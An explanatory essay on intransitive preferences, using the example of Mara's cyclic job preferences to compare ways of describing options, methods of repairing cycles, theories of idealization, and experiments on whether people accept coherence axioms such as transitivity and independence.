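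The test depends on honest answers. Once Mara has seen the cycle in her preferences, she might seize on any difference that would excuse her, and a leading question from the adviser might suggest one. He would learn more by first asking what the clinic post would mean to her in each comparison, and only then pointing out the cycle.

### What people can distinguish and care about

Another proposal is to count options as different only if the person can tell them apart and cares about the difference.

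Whether a person can tell two options apart is a poor test of whether they are different options. The coffee drinker can tell one lump of sugar from three, but cannot tell either from two. If cups that taste the same to her were the same option, one lump would be the same option as two, and two the same as three, so one would be the same as three, even though she can tell those apart. By the same reasoning, all 1,001 settings on the self-torturer's dial would be a single option, even though the lowest delivers no current and the highest causes agony.

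A better test is whether the person cares about the difference. Mamou points out that decision theorists already assume something like this. Leonard Savage, who wrote one of the subject's founding works, required descriptions of a decision to leave out nothing relevant. In a textbook choice between bets on the colour of a ball, for example, we assume that people care only about the money and not about how pretty the colours are. Maurice has offered two descriptions of his holidays, and at most one can include everything he cares about and nothing else. If the version with three options is complete, his preferences are incoherent, but if he also cares about cowardice, that version is incomplete and he has no cycle. Mamou concludes that transitivity is not empty, and that Broome blames decision theory for not settling how to describe a decision, which has to be done before the theory is applied.

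This limits Broome's conclusion but does not refute it. Mamou concedes that critics of Humeanism could raise the same objection to the choice of description. Mara's adviser has to choose a description before he can tell whether her preferences form a cycle.

The test at least works when someone has plainly described the same option twice. Mamou discusses an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman in which a disease threatens to kill 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. But most also prefer a programme with a one-third chance that nobody dies and a two-thirds chance that 600 die to one in which 400 die for certain. If people care only about how many live and die, each programme in the first pair is the same as one in the second, and their preferences conflict.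 An observer can see this without settling how much risk is acceptable, just by asking people whether they care about the difference between being saved and not dying. Most would presumably say they do not.

Mara's case is harder, because the main evidence that she cares what she turns down for the clinic is the preference that completes her cycle. If the adviser infers the concern from that preference alone, he can explain away any cycle, so he needs separate evidence. She might have turned down prestigious work before to help patients, or feel ashamed at the thought of refusing the clinic for a research career. He could collect this evidence about her psychology without sharing her concern.

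### Limits that nobody would mind

A defender of coherence could instead admit that some judgements about value are necessary and argue that they are harmless. Few people would object to a rule that Mara must be indifferent between two copies of the same job offer, one in blue ink and one in black. This rule does require indifference, but it would hardly ever override anything a person valued.

The rule also doesn't settle whether Mara has a cycle. To treat her preferences as cyclic over her objections, the adviser would need a rule forbidding her to care which post she gives up for the clinic. Many people care about what they give up, so this rule would not be harmless.

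A more general ban on describing an option by what the alternative was would also go too far, since it would forbid Sen's guest to distinguish taking the last apple from taking one of two. Allowing only reasonable concerns would not be enough either. Filipović imagines Maurice preferring mountaineering to staying home for a different reason. At home he would watch a documentary about mountains, and he would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. It is hard to say whether feeling silly is a justifier. If it is, Herb's hatred of buying Fiat instead of Volkswagen may be one too. If it is not, Maurice can reasonably ask why he should ignore something that matters to him. Broome would need to list the feelings that people may rationally take into account, and any such list would contain value judgements.

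Filipović prefers to describe options coarsely, as things a person can choose or exchange whatever the alternatives are. The clinic post is then one option, although $100 from a thief and $100 from a friend could still be two, because the money's history does not depend on what else was on offer. Filipović accepts that Maurice's preferences then form a cycle and concludes that a cycle can be rational. An adviser could use these descriptions without judging Mara's concerns, but only if he stopped regarding her cycle as a mistake. If he used them and still insisted on transitivity, he would be treating one of her reasons as if it did not count.

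### How much of the objection depends on description

Broome's argument supports the objection that an adviser substitutes his own judgement for the person's, at least in describing the options. Anyone who applies a ban on cycles must decide what the options are, and an adviser who decides this for Mara may find a cycle she does not have or miss one she has.

But Broome's conclusion is about rationality, and Mara's adviser is asking what she values. Broome needs a standard that does not come from Herb, because a theory of rationality must give us grounds to criticise Herb even if he sincerely cares which company he turned down. An adviser who only wants to know what Herb values can accept the concern, however odd it is. Accepting such concerns weakens the ban on cycles, which then applies only to people whose preferences are still circular when they describe the options in their own way.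 Most people with an unusual concern will escape it. This is a small loss for someone who wants minimal coherence, because removing a cycle that a person does not recognise would not help to discover that person's values.

The objection is therefore strongest when the adviser overrules the person's own description of the options, and it has little force when he accepts that description. If Mara says the clinic post is the same job to her whatever she turns down for it, her preferences form a cycle under her own description, and the adviser has found it without deciding for her which differences matter.

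## Choosing among the possible repairs

Suppose Mara's preferences form a cycle even under her own description of the options. If she wants a best option among the three posts, she needs a *repair*, meaning a change to her attitudes that makes them meet the ban on cycles. For each pair of posts, she could prefer the first, prefer the second or prefer neither, so her preferences could follow any of 27 patterns. Only two of these, hers and its reverse, are cycles. The ban permits the other 25, so the adviser needs a further reason to recommend one of them. If he wants to leave her values alone, the natural choice is the pattern closest to the one she has, but several ways of measuring closeness give different results.

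### Counting reversals

The simplest measure of the distance between Mara's preferences and a ranking *P* is the number of preferences that *P* reverses, that is, the number of pairs for which she has *x* ≻ *y* but *P* puts *y* above *x*. The table gives this number for each ranking of the three posts, along with the total she would pay to act on the reversed preferences.

| Ranking | Preferences it reverses | Number | Total |
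|---|---|---|---|
| Research, teaching, clinic | Clinic over research | 1 | $100 |
| Clinic, research, teaching | Teaching over clinic | 1 | $200 |
| Teaching, clinic, research | Research over teaching | 1 | $300 |
| Research, clinic, teaching | Teaching over clinic, clinic over research | 2 | $300 |
| Teaching, research, clinic | Research over teaching, clinic over research | 2 | $400 |
| Clinic, teaching, research | Research over teaching, teaching over clinic | 2 | $500 |

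Each of three rankings reverses only one of Mara's preferences, and each puts a different post first, so counting reversals does not rule out any post. Mara could also drop a preference without reversing it. If she stopped preferring the clinic to research, research would be the only post to which she preferred no other. But she could instead drop one of the other two preferences, which would leave the clinic or teaching in that position.

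A tie like this can hide a choice between values. The woman who preferred whichever job was better on two of pay, hours and colleagues had the same cycle as Mara. Of the three rankings closest to her preferences, one orders the jobs by pay alone, another by hours alone and the third by colleagues alone. An adviser who picked one of these rankings at random would keep one of her concerns and discard the other two.

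Economists use similar counts to compare a person's choices with a ranking. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, look for the ranking closest to the choices "in terms of welfare loss". For each choice, they count the available options that a ranking puts above the one the person took. If *f*(*A*, *a*) is the share of observations in which the person faces the set of options *A* and takes *a*, the closest ranking *P* is the one that minimises

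Σ *f*(*A*, *a*) × (number of options in *A* that *P* ranks above *a*),

where the sum runs over all the observed choices. The minimum is their *swaps index*, which measures how inconsistent the choices are. Suppose someone chooses consistently among ten jobs except on one occasion. If she took the second-best job that time, she passed over one better job, and if she took the worst, she passed over nine. The swaps index treats the second slip as nine times as serious. An older measure, by Houtman and Maks, finds the smallest number of choices that one would have to discard to make the rest consistent, and it treats the two slips alike.

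If the adviser asks Mara about each pair of posts once, her three closest rankings also tie on the swaps index. Apesteguia and Ballester prove that almost all possible sets of data have a single closest ranking, and this tie is easy to break. If he asks about the clinic and research twice, and about each of the other pairs once, the repeated question makes the ranking with research first look worse, because half of her answers now count against it and only a quarter count against each of its two rivals.

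Apesteguia and Ballester also show that the closest ranking is the person's true one if, for any two options, the person takes the better one more often than the worse one from the sets that contain both. People who have a ranking and make random errors of several common kinds meet this condition. Lu and Netzer extended the index to consumers' purchases and found that a similar condition holds in some models of behaviour but not in others. If Mara always chooses as she says she would, she fails Apesteguia and Ballester's condition whichever ranking is true, because she always takes the worse post from at least one pair. Her cycle may also not be an error. Response times and choice frequencies can help separate noise from genuine preferences, and in two datasets they indicate that a substantial proportion of violations of transitivity are genuine.

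### Weighing preferences by what she would pay

The adviser could break the tie by giving more weight to Mara's stronger preferences. Each ranking would then be scored by the total of *w*(*x*, *y*), the amount she would pay to exchange *y* for *x*, over the preferences it reverses. The last column of the table gives these totals. The repair with the lowest total, $100, reverses her preference for the clinic over research and ranks research first, teaching second and the clinic third.

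Dean and Martin (2016), in *Measuring Rationality with the Minimum Cost of Revealed Preference Violations*, apply the same idea to shopping. Their index is the lowest cost of breaking all the cycles in a household's purchases. If a household buys one basket of goods when another would have cost $5 less, that preference has a weight of 5. An earlier version, *Testing for Rationality with Consumption Data* (2011), studied 977 households in Denver over two years. Breaking every cycle meant discarding preferences worth only 0.16% of the average household's spending. That figure alone does not show near-perfect consistency, because households choosing at random from the same budgets would have averaged only 0.45%. Dean and Martin note that one could use other weights, since the weighting is "an input to rather than an output of the index".

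To reach Mara's result, the adviser needs to know only which of her three preferences is weakest, not the exact sums. Every ranking reverses at least one preference, and only this one reverses the weakest alone, so any weights that increase with the strength of a preference will favour it.

However, $100 is a misleading measure of how much Mara would have to change. Suppose the sums measure differences in value, and she keeps the other two as they are. Research is then worth $300 more to her than teaching, and teaching $200 more than the clinic, so she should be willing to pay $500 to exchange the clinic for research. At present she would pay $100 for the opposite exchange, so her valuation of that pair has to move by $600. If she reversed her preference for teaching over the clinic instead, the clinic would have to go from being worth $200 less than teaching to $400 more. If she reversed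 her preference for research over teaching, research would have to go from being worth $300 more than teaching to $300 less. Each repair requires a change of $600, so by this measure the three tie again. Reversing the weakest preference is the smallest change only if we count the strength of the preference she gives up and ignore how far her valuation has to move.

The $600 is also the amount an exploiter could take from Mara in one trip around the cycle. In *The money pump as a measure of revealed preference violations*, Echenique, Lee and Shum measure how serious a consumer's inconsistencies are by how much money someone could extract from the consumer. The adviser can use this method to measure Mara's inconsistency, but not to choose a ranking to replace it.

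### Fitting a value to each post

The adviser could also try to correct all three preferences a little instead of reversing one. He would assign each post a value, *v*, and choose the values whose differences come closest to the sums she would pay. The usual method, least squares, minimises

[*v*(research) − *v*(teaching) − 300]² + [*v*(teaching) − *v*(clinic) − 200]² + [*v*(clinic) − *v*(research) − 100]².

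Only differences between values matter, so we can make the values add up to zero. The best value for each post is then a third of its net total, which is what Mara would pay to get the post minus what she would pay to exchange it for others:

*v*(research) = (300 − 100)/3 ≈ 66.7

*v*(teaching) = (200 − 300)/3 ≈ −33.3

*v*(clinic) = (100 − 200)/3 ≈ −33.3

Research comes out $100 above the other two posts, which tie. The method subtracts $200 from each of her sums. Her $300 preference for research over teaching becomes $100, her $200 preference for teaching over the clinic disappears, and her $100 preference for the clinic over research becomes a $100 preference for research over the clinic.

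Jiang, Lim and colleagues developed this method in *Statistical ranking and combinatorial Hodge theory* (2008) to rank things such as films from large, incomplete sets of ratings. They separate the comparisons into a part that fits a ranking and a circular part, and use the size of the circular part to judge whether the ranking is worth using. The basic measure of circularity is the sum around a loop of three, which for Mara is 300 + 200 + 100 = 600. A consistent person's sum would be zero because her gains and losses around the loop would cancel. The squares of Mara's three amounts add up to 140,000, and the squares of what the fitted values leave unexplained add up to 120,000, so six-sevenths of the pattern is circular. Jiang and colleagues advise against assigning any overall ranking when the circular part is this large, but they also warn that cycles need not be errors.

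The fitted values depend heavily on squaring the differences. Jiang and colleagues also consider adding up the differences without squaring them, which gives extreme answers less influence. For Mara, the smallest possible total is then $600, and each of the six rankings has values that achieve it, so this method doesn't single out a ranking, whereas squaring put research first.

Least squares can also let one comparison affect another that seems unrelated. Suppose Mara would pay $1,000 to exchange the factory post for research or for teaching, and $1,100 to exchange it for the clinic. With four posts, each post's value is a quarter of its net total, so research gets 300, the clinic 250, teaching 225 and the factory −775. The clinic now ranks above teaching, although she would pay $200 to exchange the clinic for teaching and has not been offered the factory post. This ranking reverses two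 of her three original preferences. An adviser might defend it by saying that all her comparisons are evidence about what each post is worth to her. Mara might reply that the adviser should rely on her direct comparison of teaching and the clinic.

### Keeping only what no repair disputes

A cautious adviser might accept only the preferences that appear in all three one-reversal rankings. The preferences for research over teaching, teaching over the clinic, and the clinic over research each appear in only two. All three rankings put the factory post last, but they have nothing else in common.

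Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, reaches the same result by a general rule. It ranks *x* at least as high as *y* if and only if, for every option *z*,

- *z* ≿ *x* implies *z* ≿ *y*, and
- *y* ≿ *z* implies *x* ≿ *z*.

For *x* to pass the test against *y*, anything Mara likes at least as much as *x* she must also like at least as much as *y*, and anything she likes no more than *y* she must also like no more than *x*. Research fails against teaching because she prefers the clinic to research but not to teaching. The other two preferences in the cycle fail in the same way, while all three posts pass against the factory.

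Two of the principles from which Nishimura derives the rule show why it cannot do better. *Prudence* forbids inferring that someone likes *x* at least as much as *y* unless her own preferences include that comparison. *Neutrality* requires the result not to depend on the names of the options. Suppose a rule kept Mara's preference for research over teaching. If we renamed research "teaching", teaching "clinic" and the clinic "research", her preferences would have the same pattern, so a neutral rule would have to keep her other two preferences as well. Since the inferred ranking must be transitive, keeping all three would mean ranking teaching at least as high as research, which prudence forbids. So no prudent and neutral rule can rank the three posts using only the direction of her preferences. An adviser who wants a ranking needs more information, such as the sums.

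Even this cautious rule can add preferences a person doesn't have. The coffee drinker prefers three lumps of sugar to one, but she can't taste the difference between one and two or between two and three. Nishimura's rule still ranks three lumps above two and two above one, based on her preference for three over one. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, also keep only part of a person's original preferences, but they require that part to satisfy independence as well as transitivity. That would remove some of a cautious gambler's preferences even though they contain no cycle to repair.

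For Mara, keeping only the undisputed part avoids imposing a ranking, but it doesn't help her choose among the three posts she wants. It also gives up preferences she holds quite firmly.

### When kinds of attitude disagree

In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) consider a different kind of incoherence, which is disagreement between four layers of a person's preferences: short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values. They propose that AI systems should keep this disagreement below a set limit, and they suggest a way to measure it for each form the preferences might take. If each layer ranks the options, the measure is Kendall's tau, which depends on how many pairs two rankings put in opposite orders. If each layer assigns utilities, it is the distance between the utilities. If each layer gives the probability of choosing each option, it is the Jensen–Shannon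 divergence, which measures how far two sets of probabilities differ.

Suppose Mara's short-term wants rank the clinic first, research second and teaching third, while her values rank research first, teaching second and the clinic third. The two rankings disagree about two of the three pairs. She could reduce the disagreement score to zero by changing her wants to match her values or her values to match her wants. Kanwal and Tran discuss someone who works to support a family but whose job starts to undermine family life, and they suggest that such a person may need to revise the goal of earning more. That is sensible, because the income was only a means of supporting the family. But this reason depends on what the person's goals are for, which a measure of disagreement does not include.

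### Too many ideal selves

The same difficulty arises for idealization in general. A person's actual attitudes could develop in many coherent and well-informed ways, yet subjectivists who appeal to what people would want under ideal conditions usually assume that each person has one ideal self.

An environmentalist might want health, happiness, interesting work and close relationships, and have a very strong desire to protect the environment. She could satisfy these desires as a conservationist, a marine biologist, a climate scientist or an investor in green technology, but perhaps also as an eco-terrorist who finds friendship, purpose and intellectual challenge in blowing up power stations. Coherence alone does not exclude the last option. Someone who believes in objective values can rule it out because it is wrong to endanger people, but that reason is not available to a subjectivist.

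If she has a single ideal self who can appreciate all these lives, that self may find several of them equally attractive and be unable to choose. If no single self can appreciate them all, she has several ideal selves who disagree. The conservationist would be horrified by the terrorist's violence, and the terrorist would despise the conservationist's modest contribution. No further ideal self can settle the dispute, since each of these selves already meets every condition.

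Even the obvious answer, that her ideal self is the one that keeps as many of her present values as possible, needs a defence. Most people accept that a good life can involve satisfying one desire less in order to satisfy others more. If the environmentalist may accept worse health in return for doing far more for the environment, it is unclear why she may not also give up caring about her health. It is also unclear how to count what she keeps. One ideal self might keep the greatest number of her values, another her strongest values, and a third those she has held longest. And if her present attitudes need correcting, we can ask why staying close to them should be an advantage.

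This last point is stronger against idealization as a theory of what is good for people than against Dorsey's use of it. If the aim is to improve someone's values, favoring an ideal self whose values are close to her present ones needs a justification. But Dorsey uses idealization to identify the values she already has, and an ideal self with very different values is no guide to those. Even then, closeness would have to pick out a single ideal self, and in Mara's case it may not.

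Another proposal is to let the ideal selves vote. This might work for the environmentalist, since the more extreme selves would probably lose. But suppose Mara's voters are the three coherent selves who each reverse a different one of her preferences. Two of the three prefer research to teaching, two prefer teaching to the clinic, and two prefer the clinic to research, so the majority preferences form the same cycle that the vote was meant to remove. If each self instead gives two points to its first choice and one to its second, the three posts tie with three points each.

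A third proposal lets the actual self decide. On this view, a person should do what she would be told by whichever ideal self she would choose to be if she knew about all the candidates, and she is free to choose any of them. It may seem odd to give this choice to someone whose poor information and muddled desires were the reason for idealizing. The reply is that every candidate is already coherent and well informed, so she cannot go wrong by choosing among them. She also cannot simply switch to another the next day, because by then the candidates will have taken into account her choice and what she has invested in it.

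This proposal respects the person's authority better than a vote does, and it resembles what people do when they turn down a job because of the kind of person it would make them. But it works only if the actual self would make a definite choice. If Mara judges the candidates by the posts they favour, she will prefer the self that favours research to the one that favours teaching, and so on around the same cycle. She can avoid the cycle only by considering something else about them, such as which of their lives she would be proud to have led.

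If she does choose, she will have decided what kind of person to be. That may be an excellent way to settle on a career, but it does not support the claim that repairing her preferences reveals values she already had, because before she chose, none of the possible repairs represented her better than the others.

### Why behaviour cannot settle the matter

An adviser can never work out from Mara's behaviour alone which of her three preferences was the mistake, however much of it he observes. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) prove this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They wrote about AI systems that try to infer what people want from what they do, but the result applies equally to a human observer.

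Let π stand for everything a person would do in every possible situation. An observer wants to explain π by two things he can't see. One is a reward function *R*, which measures how much the person values each action in each situation. The other is a *planner* *p*, which turns values into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The pair (*p*, *R*) explains the behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π. The theorem is that for every π and every *R*, there is a *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π. The proof is short, since *p* could be a planner that produces π whatever the person values. So even if we knew all of a person's behaviour, it would be compatible with any values.

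Scientists often face several explanations that fit the data and choose the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this doesn't help here. They measure the complexity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that explains π also contains enough information to compute π, by applying *p* to *R*. So no explanation can be much simpler than π itself. But three absurd explanations take hardly any more information than π:

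- The person values nothing and simply behaves this way.
- The person values doing exactly what she does in each situation and never makes a mistake.
- The person values the opposite of everything she does and always chooses the worst action.

These are therefore among the simplest explanations of anyone's behaviour. The second is similar to counting a post as a different option depending on which alternative it is compared with. It fits Mara's choices perfectly, although she does not describe the posts that way.

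A further problem is that any explanation that seems reasonable can be reversed without changing the behaviour it predicts. Define −*p* as the planner that treats any reward function as *p* would treat its opposite, so that (−*p*)(*R*) = *p*(−*R*). Then (−*p*)(−*R*) = *p*(*R*) = π. Reversing both the values and the planner adds almost nothing to the length of the program. For example, suppose the adviser thinks Mara values research most, then teaching, then the clinic, and that she makes a mistake when she chooses the clinic over research. On the reversed explanation, she values the clinic most, then teaching, then research, so she is right to choose the clinic over research and makes mistakes in the other two comparisons. Simplicity gives him almost no reason to favour either explanation.

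The result about simplicity depends on the programming language, because someone could design a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore restrict the result to languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also argue, without a proof, that sensible explanations are more complex than the absurd ones, because a sensible explanation has to specify which biases people have and how strong each one is.

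An observer can make progress only by making assumptions about what people are likely to value or what counts as a mistake, which Armstrong and Mindermann call *normative assumptions*. Apesteguia and Ballester make one when they assume that people choose the better of two options more often than the worse. An adviser would make another if he assumed that a person's weakest preferences are the most likely to be mistaken, or that people are usually right when they later call one of their own choices a mistake. What Mara says is part of her behaviour, so her answers can help the adviser only if he assumes that they are good evidence of her values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, and infer that people must already share many of these assumptions.

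They also consider looking at how a decision is made. In their example, Alice is playing poker against Bob and holds a hand that almost certainly wins. Bob has been betting very confidently, and Alice decides to call. She may want the money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that his hand is better. These aims are opposites, but they lead to the same action. If we could inspect her reasoning and knew what its steps stood for, we could tell which aim she had by seeing whether she relied on the cards or on Bob's manner.

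The adviser could look at Mara's reasoning in a similar way. He might find that she considered everything about the posts in two of her comparisons but only the colleagues when she compared the clinic with research. That would be a good reason to suspect the third preference if he assumes that a judgement based on more considerations is a better guide to what she values. Most people, probably including Mara, would accept this assumption, but it concerns which of her judgements have authority, and he could not have learned that from her choices.

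### When the smallest change is a neutral rule

A rule that favours the smallest change works best when nearly all of a person's attitudes fit together. Suppose someone compares ten jobs in pairs, and 44 of her 45 answers fit a single ranking, but she also says that she prefers the job at the bottom to the one at the top. Reversing that answer alone would repair her preferences. Keeping it would mean reversing at least eight others, because each of the eight jobs in between forms a separate cycle with those two. Here the smallest change is good evidence of what she values, since a firm ranking with one slip explains her answers much better than eight slips that all happen to fit the same ranking, and she would probably agree.

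Mara's preferences contain no such evidence. Each of the three conflicts with the other two taken together, so if one is a slip, it could be any of them. The adviser can recommend a ranking only by deciding what makes one preference matter more than another. If he relies on the sums, he assumes that she would pay most for what she values most, which may be false. She might offer only $100 to exchange research for the clinic because she dislikes putting a price on helping patients, and $300 to exchange teaching for research because she has had a bad week with a noisy class. Similarly, the recovering addict may crave the drug more intensely than he wants to abstain, so a rule of giving up the weaker attitude would require him to give up his wish to abstain.

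The adviser could instead protect the preferences she has held longest, or those on which most of her other plans depend. Each of these standards gives a precise meaning to "smallest change", and they could easily lead to different careers. To choose between them, he must judge which of her attitudes matter, even if he then applies the standard without any opinion about the jobs.

This judgement could be Mara's own. She might already think that when her preferences conflict, she should give up the one for which she would pay least. If so, he can use her standard to work out that research comes first. But if she has never considered how to settle such conflicts, he cannot claim to have found the ranking in her preferences, because he supplied the standard that produced it.

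## Asking the person: experiments on accepting coherence conditions

Mara's adviser could avoid supplying a standard of his own by asking her whether she accepts the ban on cycles and, if she does, which of her preferences she wants to give up. If she accepts the ban and makes that choice herself, the judgement is arguably hers.

At a conference in Paris in 1952, Maurice Allais asked Leonard Savage to choose between gambles, and Savage's answers violated independence, which his own theory required. On reflection he changed them, and he later wrote that he had "corrected an error". Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, quote this remark and base their definition of a mistake on it. They count a choice as a mistake if it violates a condition and the person would not stand by the choice after understanding both the condition and what their choices imply. Under this definition,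 only the person who made a choice can show that it was a mistake.

### Arguing with people about their choices

In 1968 Kenneth MacCrimmon gave people decisions designed to make them violate the usual coherence conditions, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. His participants found transitivity compelling and generally wanted to correct their violations of it. But someone who changes an answer while talking to an expert on decision-making may do so out of embarrassment rather than conviction.

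In *Who Accepts Savage's Axiom?* (1974), Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave 29 people hypothetical gambles like Allais's. Each person then read a written argument against their choices, whether those choices had violated independence or respected it. Few people changed their answers, and the most common response was still to violate independence.

This was weak evidence, with so few participants and no money at stake, but *Reconsidering mistakes* (Bayle, Dubois and Varaine, 2026) reports that two much larger studies have since replicated the result. One had 147 participants, whose pay depended on their choices. At first, 60 of them violated independence and 87 respected it. Each then read an argument for the opposite behaviour and chose again. Of the 60 violators, 32 switched to respecting independence, but 33 of the other 87 switched to violating it, which left 61 violators. Of these, 50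 violated it in the way that Allais had defended as reasonable, whereas the violations before the arguments had been split fairly evenly between the two possible directions.

The argument for independence persuaded more than half of the violators to correct themselves, but the argument against it also persuaded more than a third of the people who read it. The experimenters would have missed this second effect if they had presented only the first argument, so an adviser who wants to know whether Mara accepts a condition should also give her the case against it. The participants do not seem to have simply agreed with whatever they read, since they followed the argument for independence significantly more often than the argument against it.

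### Choosing to be bound by a condition

In these experiments, people considered a condition only after they had broken it and only as it applied to a particular choice. Nielsen and Rehbeck asked about the conditions first. Their main experiment had three stages and 110 participants, mostly undergraduates at Ohio State University.

In the first stage, participants saw rules about gambles with prizes between $0 and $30. Coloured circles stood for the gambles, and participants did not know which gambles they would face. For each rule, they decided whether to have it determine their choice or to choose themselves. Someone who accepted transitivity, and who chose A over B and B over C, would automatically receive A rather than C. Any of these decisions could determine their pay, so they had a reason to accept only rules they wanted to follow. The test was fairly demanding because people generally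 dislike having choices made for them.

Two of the rules were transitivity and independence. The other four were:

- *irrelevant alternatives*, which Sen's dinner guest broke: whoever chooses an option from a larger set also chooses it from a smaller one;
- *dominance*: if one gamble gives a better chance than another of winning more than any given sum, choose it;
- *branch independence*: if two gambles share a part, replacing that part with something else in both does not change which one a person prefers;
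- *consistency*: whoever chooses one gamble over another always does so.

In the second stage, participants made 33 choices between gambles, many of which had led people to break these rules in earlier experiments. In the third stage, they saw each case in which their choices conflicted with a rule they had accepted. They could change the choices, drop the rule, do both or leave the conflict as it was. The last three columns of the table give percentages of conflicts, not of people.

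| Condition | Accepted it | Of these, broke it | Changed choices to fit | Dropped the condition | Left the conflict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transitivity | 83% | 43% | 66% | 5% | 17% |
| Irrelevant alternatives | 83% | 38% | 78% | 2% | 19% |
| Independence | 83% | 75% | 34% | 16% | 47% |
| Dominance | 90% | 85% | 29% | 21% | 49% |
| Branch independence | 82% | 24% | 55% | 0% | 41% |
| Consistency | 85% | 46% | 79% | 0% | 13% |

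Across all 468 conflicts, participants changed their choices to fit the condition in 47% of cases, dropped the condition in 13%, and left the conflict in place in 37%. Nielsen and Rehbeck conclude that about half of the violations were mistakes by the participants' own standards. Accepting a condition did not make people more likely to follow it. Those who accepted a condition broke it 30% of the time, compared with 24% for those who did not, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

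The conflicts that people left alone are harder to interpret. Some participants may have been tired, since in a version of the experiment that charged people $1 to make their own choice instead of using a rule, they left 33% of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65% at the last. Others may not have understood the explanation. Nielsen and Rehbeck also cite the view of Itzhak Gilboa and two colleagues that a person can favour a rule in general and still make an exception, without having to give up either. Mara could likewise approve of the ban on cycles and keep all three of her preferences.

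The results for transitivity bear most directly on Mara, but the rule in the experiment not only forbade cycles but also used two choices to determine the third, which is the narrow-scope reading of transitivity. When participants broke the rule, a screen explained what it would have chosen instead. For a cycle like Mara's, that choice depends on which two preferences the screen presents as given, so the screen's layout could suggest which preference to change. Participants could change any of the three choices, but Nielsen and Rehbeck's main results show only how often they removed a cycle, not which choice they reversed.

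### Whether people were only being agreeable

Participants might accept any rule that an experimenter puts in front of them, so Nielsen and Rehbeck also offered the opposite of each rule. Under the opposite of transitivity, someone who chooses A over B and B over C gets C rather than A. On average, only 11% of participants accepted an opposite rule. When their choices conflicted with an opposite rule they had accepted, they changed the choices to fit it in 20% of cases and dropped the rule in 35%. In the 22 conflicts with the opposite of transitivity, nobody changed their choices to fit the rule, and participants dropped it half the time. This is good evidence that people who changed their choices to fit transitivity were responding to its content.

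The evidence for independence is much weaker. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested it again online with 500 college-educated Americans, of whom 75% accepted independence and 25% accepted its opposite. When participants' choices conflicted with independence, they changed the choices to fit it in 31% of cases, the same rate as for its opposite. These revisions therefore show only that some people will adjust their choices to fit a rule they have already accepted, even a bad one.

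The online participants also took a test of cognitive reflection, which uses questions with tempting wrong answers. Those who scored below average changed their choices to fit independence about twice as often as they dropped it (36% against 17%). Those who scored above average did the two about equally often (27% against 30%). If changing one's choices showed insight into the condition, one would expect the opposite pattern. Nielsen and Rehbeck warn that this is only a correlation, and people with low scores may have been less sure of their original choices.

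Benjamin, Fontana and Kimball (2020), in *Reconsidering Risk Aversion*, asked 596 Cornell students to make hypothetical choices about investing for retirement, in which the outcomes were amounts to spend each year from the age of 65. The students received a fixed payment, and 237 of them returned for a second session two to four weeks later. When a student answered two versions of the same question differently, the researchers showed both answers together, asked whether it made sense for them to be the same or different, and let the student change either, both or neither. About half of the opportunities to revise, however, came when a student's answers were already consistent. Students who attended both sessions revised 46.0% of their inconsistent answers but only 1.9% of their consistent ones, so they were not changing answers just because they had been asked about them.

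Among the same 237 students, cycles fell from 38.1% of the possible cases in their initial answers to 5.3% at the end of the second session. Other inconsistencies fell from 22.4% to 8.4%. The exception was a condition requiring students to ignore how things might have gone in circumstances that did not arise. Violations of it did not decline, which suggests that the students did not feel obliged to remove every inconsistency the survey showed them.

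The fall in cycles is impressive, but it is partly due to the method students were given for removing them. Students with a cycle were invited to rank the options, and any ranking removes the cycle. They could decline, so those who ranked the options presumably thought a ranking made sense, but they may not have had that ranking before they were asked for one.

### Later tests of the result

Bayle and colleagues reanalysed Nielsen and Rehbeck's data. The original analysis had pooled the conditions, which gave more weight to conditions with more questions and to people with more violations. Bayle and colleagues confirmed that people prefer each of the six conditions to its opposite. But when they analysed each condition separately, they found that for only two, transitivity and irrelevant alternatives, people revised their choices significantly more often to fit the condition than to fit its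 opposite.

The original experiment may have had too little data to find a difference for some of the other conditions. It produced only eight conflicts with the opposite of branch independence and seven with the opposite of consistency. The online study had far more data on independence and also found no difference.

Bayle and colleagues then ran a new online experiment on irrelevant alternatives with 451 Americans. Of these, 78% accepted the condition, but 51% accepted its opposite, so at least 29% must have accepted both. Many participants evidently did not understand the rules or did not much care. People who had accepted and broken the condition corrected an average of 21% of their violations, compared with 7% for its opposite. This confirms that the condition itself has some appeal, but most violations remained after people had seen them.

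These experiments suggest that people correct violations of simple conditions but fail to recognise violations of complicated ones. Dominance, independence and branch independence all involve mixing gambles, which many people find hard to follow. Alternatively, people may understand independence and reject it, as Allais did. The experiment in which arguments persuaded people to adopt Allais's pattern supports this explanation for at least some of them.

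Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, suspected that Nielsen and Rehbeck's design had made the conditions look too attractive. Almost any rule seems sensible next to an absurd opposite, and the original display didn't show why someone might want to break one. Herweg and colleagues therefore dropped the opposite rules and called the conditions "choice assistants". They displayed the gambles so that participants could see what they would have won by choosing differently. They also let participants review all their choices under each condition together, whether or not they had broken it.

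For their main results, Herweg and colleagues tested 237 people in Bonn, mostly students. Dominance was still accepted by 83%, but only 68% accepted transitivity, 54% a version of consistency and 40% branch independence. They counted a violation as a mistake if the person ended up accepting the condition and making choices that fitted it, and as intentional if the person ended up declining the condition and still breaking it. About 70% of the violations they could classify this way were intentional. For transitivity, 73% were.

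Most of the disagreement with Nielsen and Rehbeck comes from whom each team counted. Nielsen and Rehbeck counted revisions only by people who had accepted a condition at the start. When Herweg and colleagues did the same, the share of intentional violations of transitivity fell from 73% to 43%. How the gambles were displayed mattered much less. Among a further 112 people who saw them in Nielsen and Rehbeck's format, 83% of classifiable violations of transitivity were intentional.

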